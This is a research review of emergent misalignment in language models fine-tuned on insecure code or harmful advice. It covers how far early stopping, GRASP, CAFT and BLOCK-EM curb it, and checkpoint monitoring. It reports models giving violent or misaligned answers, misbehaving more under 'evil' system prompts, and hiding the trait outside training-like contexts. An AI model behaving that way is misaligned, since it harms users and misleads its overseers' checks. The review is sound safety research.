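The alignment benchmark consists of 240 unfinished sentences in eight categories, including deception and power seeking. One is "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". DeepSeek-V3.1 continued it with "end the friendship" after training on secure code, but described a shooting after training on insecure code. Each model completed every sentence three times, and another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored each model's 720 completions from 0 to 10. The alignment gap is the secure model's average score minus the insecure model's, so it excludes any damage that ordinary fine-tuning does.

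Seven of the 23 pairs of runs ended with a significant gap. This happened with both seeds for DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, and with one seed for three other models. For each affected run, Schreiber and Goldstein found the latest checkpoint without a significant gap and called it safe.

| Model | Seed | Gap at the end | Safe step, of 40 | Task skill at that step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 100 | 3.06 | 8 | 93.3% |
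| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 200 | 4.42 | 8 | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 200 | 2.29 | 36 | 98.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 100 | 1.02 | 24 | 96.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 200 | 1.21 | 12 | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 200 | 1.00 | 32 | 100.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 200 | 2.06 | 28 | 87.2% |

In five of the seven runs, the safe checkpoint had at least 90% of the final skill, and the average over all seven was 93%. The right step to stop at varied widely, even between two seeds of Qwen3-235B, so the step count from one run is a poor predictor of when to stop another.

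OpenAI's fine-tuning service returns only the final model, so Schreiber and Goldstein could not stop GPT-4o early. They lowered the learning rate to 3% of the default instead. The gap shrank from 2.38 points to 0.56, and the model kept 97.7% of the skill.

A second benchmark, TruthfulQA, tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Truthfulness fell significantly in 13 runs, and in 11 of them a safe checkpoint kept 99% of the skill on average. The other two runs lost truthfulness before they had learned even 6% of the task. One of these was the DeepSeek-V3.1-Base run in the table, which was safe until step 36 by the first benchmark but only until step 3 by TruthfulQA. Fifteen runs got significantly worse on at least one benchmark, but only five got worse on both.

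### The medical runs

Early stopping did much worse when the training data contained reckless medical advice. All 12 models became misaligned on the alignment benchmark, and none had a safe checkpoint after 90% of the learning. DeepSeek-V3.1-Base had no safe checkpoint, and the last one for each of the other models came within the first four steps. Schreiber and Goldstein attribute this to overlap between the training data and the benchmark, since both concern harm to people.

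Their more encouraging medical figure, that early stopping worked in 67% of cases, covers only TruthfulQA. Seven models became less truthful, and four of them had a safe checkpoint with at least 90% of the learning done. The 67% is four out of six because it leaves out the one model with no safe checkpoint, and including that model lowers the figure to 57%.

"Learning done" also has a different meaning in the medical runs, where it is the share of the total fall in training loss rather than of the gain in task skill. Loss can be a poor guide to skill. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) fine-tuned language models to carry out multi-step tasks. Validation loss was lowest after the first epoch in 10 of 11 runs, but the checkpoint with the best task success always came from the third epoch or later.

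### What "safe" means

A checkpoint counted as safe if the gap between the secure and insecure models had a p-value of at least 0.05. A p-value that high can mean there was no gap, or that the test was too noisy to find one. With seed 100, DeepSeek-V3.1-Base ended with a gap of 1.34 points, larger than either of Qwen3-235B's gaps, yet it counted as unaffected because its p-value was 0.205.

With seed 200, the same model's final gap was 2.29 points with a p-value of 0.010, which implies a standard error of about 0.89. If the noise was similar at step 36, any gap below about 1.7 points, three-quarters of the final gap, would have counted as safe. The "98.5% of skill" in the table is therefore weak evidence that this run had a good checkpoint. The DeepSeek-V3.1 runs are more convincing because their final gaps were much larger and, in the run the paper plots, the gap stayed near zero until step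 8 and then rose sharply.

Searching backwards for the latest checkpoint that passes adds a bias. Suppose three checkpoints have real gaps, and the test detects each gap 80% of the time. If the errors are independent, at least one of the three passes with probability 1 − 0.8³, or 49%.

A stricter rule would accept a checkpoint only if the upper end of the gap's confidence interval is below a tolerance set in advance. For DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, a tolerance of half a point would require at least 12 times as much evaluation data, even if the measured gap were zero.

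The alignment benchmark serves as an unconfounded validation set, since its sentences are unrelated to code. But the paper describes no separate prompts for evaluating the chosen checkpoints. The same scores were apparently used both to select the checkpoints and to show that they were aligned, so there was no equivalent of a test set.

Schreiber and Goldstein also gave two of the early-stopped models a harder test, using system prompts (standing instructions to the model) that encouraged bad behaviour. These prompts changed the context but probably not the questions, since the number of completions under every condition matches one for each of the same 240 sentences. With an "evil" prompt, 45% of the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1's answers were misaligned, compared with 36% for the model trained on secure code and 74% for the model fully trained on insecure code. For Qwen3-235B, three such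 prompts produced misalignment rates of 43–48% after early stopping, 21–27% after secure training and 52–53% after full insecure training. Early stopping seems to have kept DeepSeek-V3.1 from acquiring most of the trait, but in Qwen3-235B it seems mainly to have kept the trait from showing under ordinary prompts.

Other remedies have the same weakness. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examined mixing in harmless data, fine-tuning on good behaviour afterwards, and inoculation prompting, which explicitly requests the bad behaviour during training. With all three, the model could behave well on generic questions but still misbehave in contexts that resembled the training data. Betley and colleagues likewise got more misaligned answers from their insecure-code models when they asked for answers formatted as Python code.

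A validation set for this purpose should therefore include each question twice, once plainly and once in the format of the training data. The developer can then choose the checkpoint whose lower score is highest, much as researchers use worst-group accuracy to choose image models.

A single average can also hide which behaviour has changed. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tracked eight kinds of misbehaviour across eight models and 13 fine-tuning datasets. Models with similar overall rates often had very different mixes of misbehaviour.

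### Conflicting evidence on timing

Betley and colleagues are more sceptical of early stopping. They evaluated Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct every 10 steps, measuring both its sampled answers and the probability it gave to misaligned choices. The secure and insecure versions began to differ in alignment at about step 40. Their coding had diverged earlier, which suggests that the insecure model learned some of the task before it became misaligned. But its task performance kept improving after step 40, so stopping there would have left it worse at the task. They conclude that mitigation will take more than a simple change to training.

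Betley and colleagues looked for the point where the curves start to separate, whereas Schreiber and Goldstein waited for a statistically significant difference in scored text. A small early rise in misalignment would count against early stopping by the first standard but could go unnoticed by the second.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found little sign that alignment can be improved without a higher loss. In most of their experiments, misalignment rose steadily as training loss fell. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, looking for one run that beat another on both loss and alignment. The few apparent successes shrank when the researchers evaluated more samples, as one would expect from noise. Financial advice resembles the medical data more than the code data, so this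 result fits the poor medical outcome. It doesn't rule out a good checkpoint for insecure code, where skill can level off while the loss is still falling.

Incidental properties of the data can also distort the timing. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few well-behaved examples seemed to undo the misalignment almost at once, but most of that effect disappeared after the researchers equalized response lengths. A curve from one dataset may therefore reflect the data's formatting as much as its content.

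Frequent checks are noisy if each one uses few questions. In the protocol from *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026), each checkpoint answers 72 questions once and is flagged if more than 6% of the scoreable answers are misaligned. The paper places the onset of noticeable misalignment at about 8%. If all 72 answers are scoreable, a checkpoint with a true misalignment rate of 8% would still go unflagged about 31% of the time.

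### Methods that target the trait

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues try to keep the trait out during training. Their method, GRASP, has three stages:

1. Fine-tune the model in the standard way with LoRA.
2. In each matrix of weight changes, find the single strongest direction, and assume that it represents the trait.
3. Discard the fine-tuned weights and train again from the original model, removing that direction from every gradient.

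This needs no labels for the trait. It depends on the trait pushing the weights in one consistent direction while the task changes them in many directions. The model keeps whatever it already represented along the trait's direction, but fine-tuning can't add to it.

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) finds candidate concepts in the network's internal activity using either principal component analysis (PCA) or a sparse autoencoder, which splits the activity into many separate features. A person identifies the unwanted concepts, and CAFT removes them from the activity during training. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues give these results for a 32-billion-parameter coding model trained on insecure code. The last column rescales their figures to match Schreiber and Goldstein's measure of skill, using the original model's 39.9% as the starting point.

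| Method | Misaligned answers | Insecure code on the task | Share of skill learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 4.0% | 93.9% | 100% |
| CAFT, PCA | 0.5% | 84.8% | 83% |
| CAFT, sparse autoencoder | 2.4% | 87.3% | 88% |
| Labelled direction, 1 epoch | 0.6% | 78.8% | 72% |
| Labelled direction, 2 epochs | 3.3% | 93.6% | 99% |
| GRASP, 2 epochs | 0.0% | 86.2% | 86% |
| GRASP, 3 epochs | 0.0% | 92.3% | 97% |

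The rates leave out incoherent answers. With those included, the rate for standard fine-tuning is 59.1% instead of 4.0%, while GRASP's remains zero.

The "labelled direction" rows report a variant that uses GRASP's projection but finds the direction from answers that a judge has marked as aligned or misaligned. With this variant, most of the misalignment came back in the second epoch, so its result depends on when training stops. GRASP itself improved with a third epoch.

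Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, also use a sparse autoencoder. They look for features that cause misalignment when strengthened in the original model and reduce it when weakened in a misaligned one, and keep 20 of them. Fine-tuning then minimizes

L = L_task + λ × (squared movement of these features in the harmful direction)

where movement is relative to the original model, and movement in the other direction costs nothing. After standard fine-tuning on bad financial advice, 40% of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's answers were misaligned. Averaged over six kinds of harmful training data, a strong penalty reduced misalignment by 93%. It lowered task performance by about 4% and made 2.7 percentage points more of the answers incoherent.

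Unlike Schreiber and Goldstein, Ustaomeroglu and Qu chose the features with one set of 44 prompts and measured the results on others. The method did better on the selection prompts, a kind of bias that using the same prompts for both steps would hide.

The main BLOCK-EM results come from one epoch of training. With more epochs, misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties. Freezing all the layers after the penalized one did not prevent this. Replacing that layer's activity with the original model's eliminated the misaligned answers, so the misalignment probably came through other features in the same layer. A developer who uses BLOCK-EM therefore still has to monitor alignment during training and decide when to stop.

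Neither the GRASP paper nor the BLOCK-EM paper includes early stopping among its baselines. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues compare GRASP with standard fine-tuning, the labelled direction and several ways of removing concepts from the network's activity. BLOCK-EM's four baselines are inoculation prompting, steering the network's activity during training, steering it afterwards, and a penalty on departing from the original model's outputs. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) describes this penalty as fragile, because a little further training without it brings the misalignment back. Schreiber and Goldstein compare early stopping with CAFT only through published results.

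It is therefore unknown how much these methods improve on a well-chosen checkpoint. The 93% average for early stopping is close to GRASP's 97%, but the models and alignment tests differ. A direct comparison would take little extra compute, because the first stage of GRASP is already a complete standard run, and saving and scoring its checkpoints would supply the baseline.

Early stopping might have done better than GRASP in one of the GRASP experiments. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on financial posts from Reddit, most of them right-leaning. The probability of a right-leaning answer to unrelated political questions rose from 0.336 to 0.473 with standard fine-tuning and to 0.397 with GRASP. But the quality of the financial advice, on a scale from 0 to 5, fell from 1.69 to 0.77 with standard fine-tuning and to 0.99 with GRASP. The model was better on both measures before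 fine-tuning, so early stopping would have kept that version unless an intermediate checkpoint did even better.

### Stopping when the labels come from a weaker model

An older line of work already showed how much early stopping depends on good validation labels. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), by Burns and colleagues, examined what happens when a strong model learns from the labels of a weaker one, as a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. The strong student can outperform its supervisor, or it can learn to reproduce the supervisor's mistakes. Success is measured by the performance gap recovered:

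PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Each term is an accuracy, and the ceiling is the accuracy of the strong model trained on true labels. A student that imitates its supervisor perfectly scores zero.

When the student was much stronger than the supervisor, its true accuracy often rose and then fell, well before the end of the first epoch. The student was learning systematic errors in the labels, much as a network learns a shortcut. It was not memorizing examples, because it had not seen any of them twice.

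Stopping at the peak raised PGR by about 5 percentage points in predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. On a set of standard language tasks, it raised PGR by 15 points over the final model and by 10 points over using the weak labels to decide when to stop. Burns and colleagues call stopping at the peak "cheating" because finding the peak requires true labels for the test data. Noise in the scores may have inflated the gains slightly.

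Here too, true labels can be more useful as training data. On a subset of the language tasks, a linear classifier trained with true labels on the original model's features averaged 72% accuracy. Fine-tuning the model on weak labels before training the classifier raised this to 78%, while fine-tuning the whole model on true labels gave 82%. The weakly supervised model had evidently learned more about the task than its answers showed, as the Waterbirds networks had before last-layer retraining.

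Adding a loss term that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradict the supervisor's, made the stopping point matter less. When the student was much stronger than the supervisor, the term reduced the advantage of using true labels instead of weak ones to choose when to stop from 15 points of PGR to about 5.

In later theoretical work, the need for early stopping depends on the setting. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) proves that, with abundant data, a student can outperform its teacher early in training, while the training loss is still large. According to the paper, early stopping is not strictly required in its setting, unlike in an earlier analysis that assumed unlimited teacher-labelled data.

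*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) adds a spurious correlation to the weak-to-strong setting. In its linear model, the student needs early stopping or a penalty on large weights if its features include many weak, irrelevant directions in which it can fit the teacher's noise. Without those directions, ordinary least squares is nearly optimal.

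The student's advantage over the teacher also depends on the mix of groups. If minority examples make up the same share of the teacher's training data and of the data it labels, the student outperforms the teacher given enough examples. If the shares differ, the advantage shrinks with the square of the difference and can disappear even with unlimited data. In that case, Liu and colleagues retrain the student on the examples it is most confident about. This improved results on Waterbirds and other image datasets without requiring group labels.

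*How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) improves the training data instead of stopping training sooner. Filtering out doubtful labels tends to leave lower-quality questions, which hurts the student model on hard problems, so the method improves both labels and questions. On two mathematical benchmarks, it recovered up to 100% of the performance gap for some models.

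### Supervised or preference training

The training objective also affects how much a language model relies on a shortcut. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compares three objectives. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce good answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it to favour a preferred answer over a rejected one. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) also uses judgments of answers, but the answers don't need to be paired.

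Researchers planted a misleading pattern in either 10% or 90% of the training examples. In some datasets, the correct answers contained an irrelevant date or word. In others, the range of answers was artificially narrow, as in arithmetic problems whose solutions all lay between 1 and 5. The researchers then tested three sizes of Llama model on broader data.

SFT did better than the preference methods on most questions about a document, with accuracies of roughly 40–48% against 30–34%. DPO and KTO did better on arithmetic at both levels of contamination. Most models did poorly on two of the three instruction-following tasks whatever the method. Raising the contamination from 10% to 90% often lowered accuracy, but sometimes left it unchanged or raised it slightly.

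Shuieh and colleagues evaluated 162 checkpoints, one for each combination of three models, nine datasets, three objectives and two levels of contamination. An objective that looks weak in this comparison might have produced a better checkpoint earlier in training.
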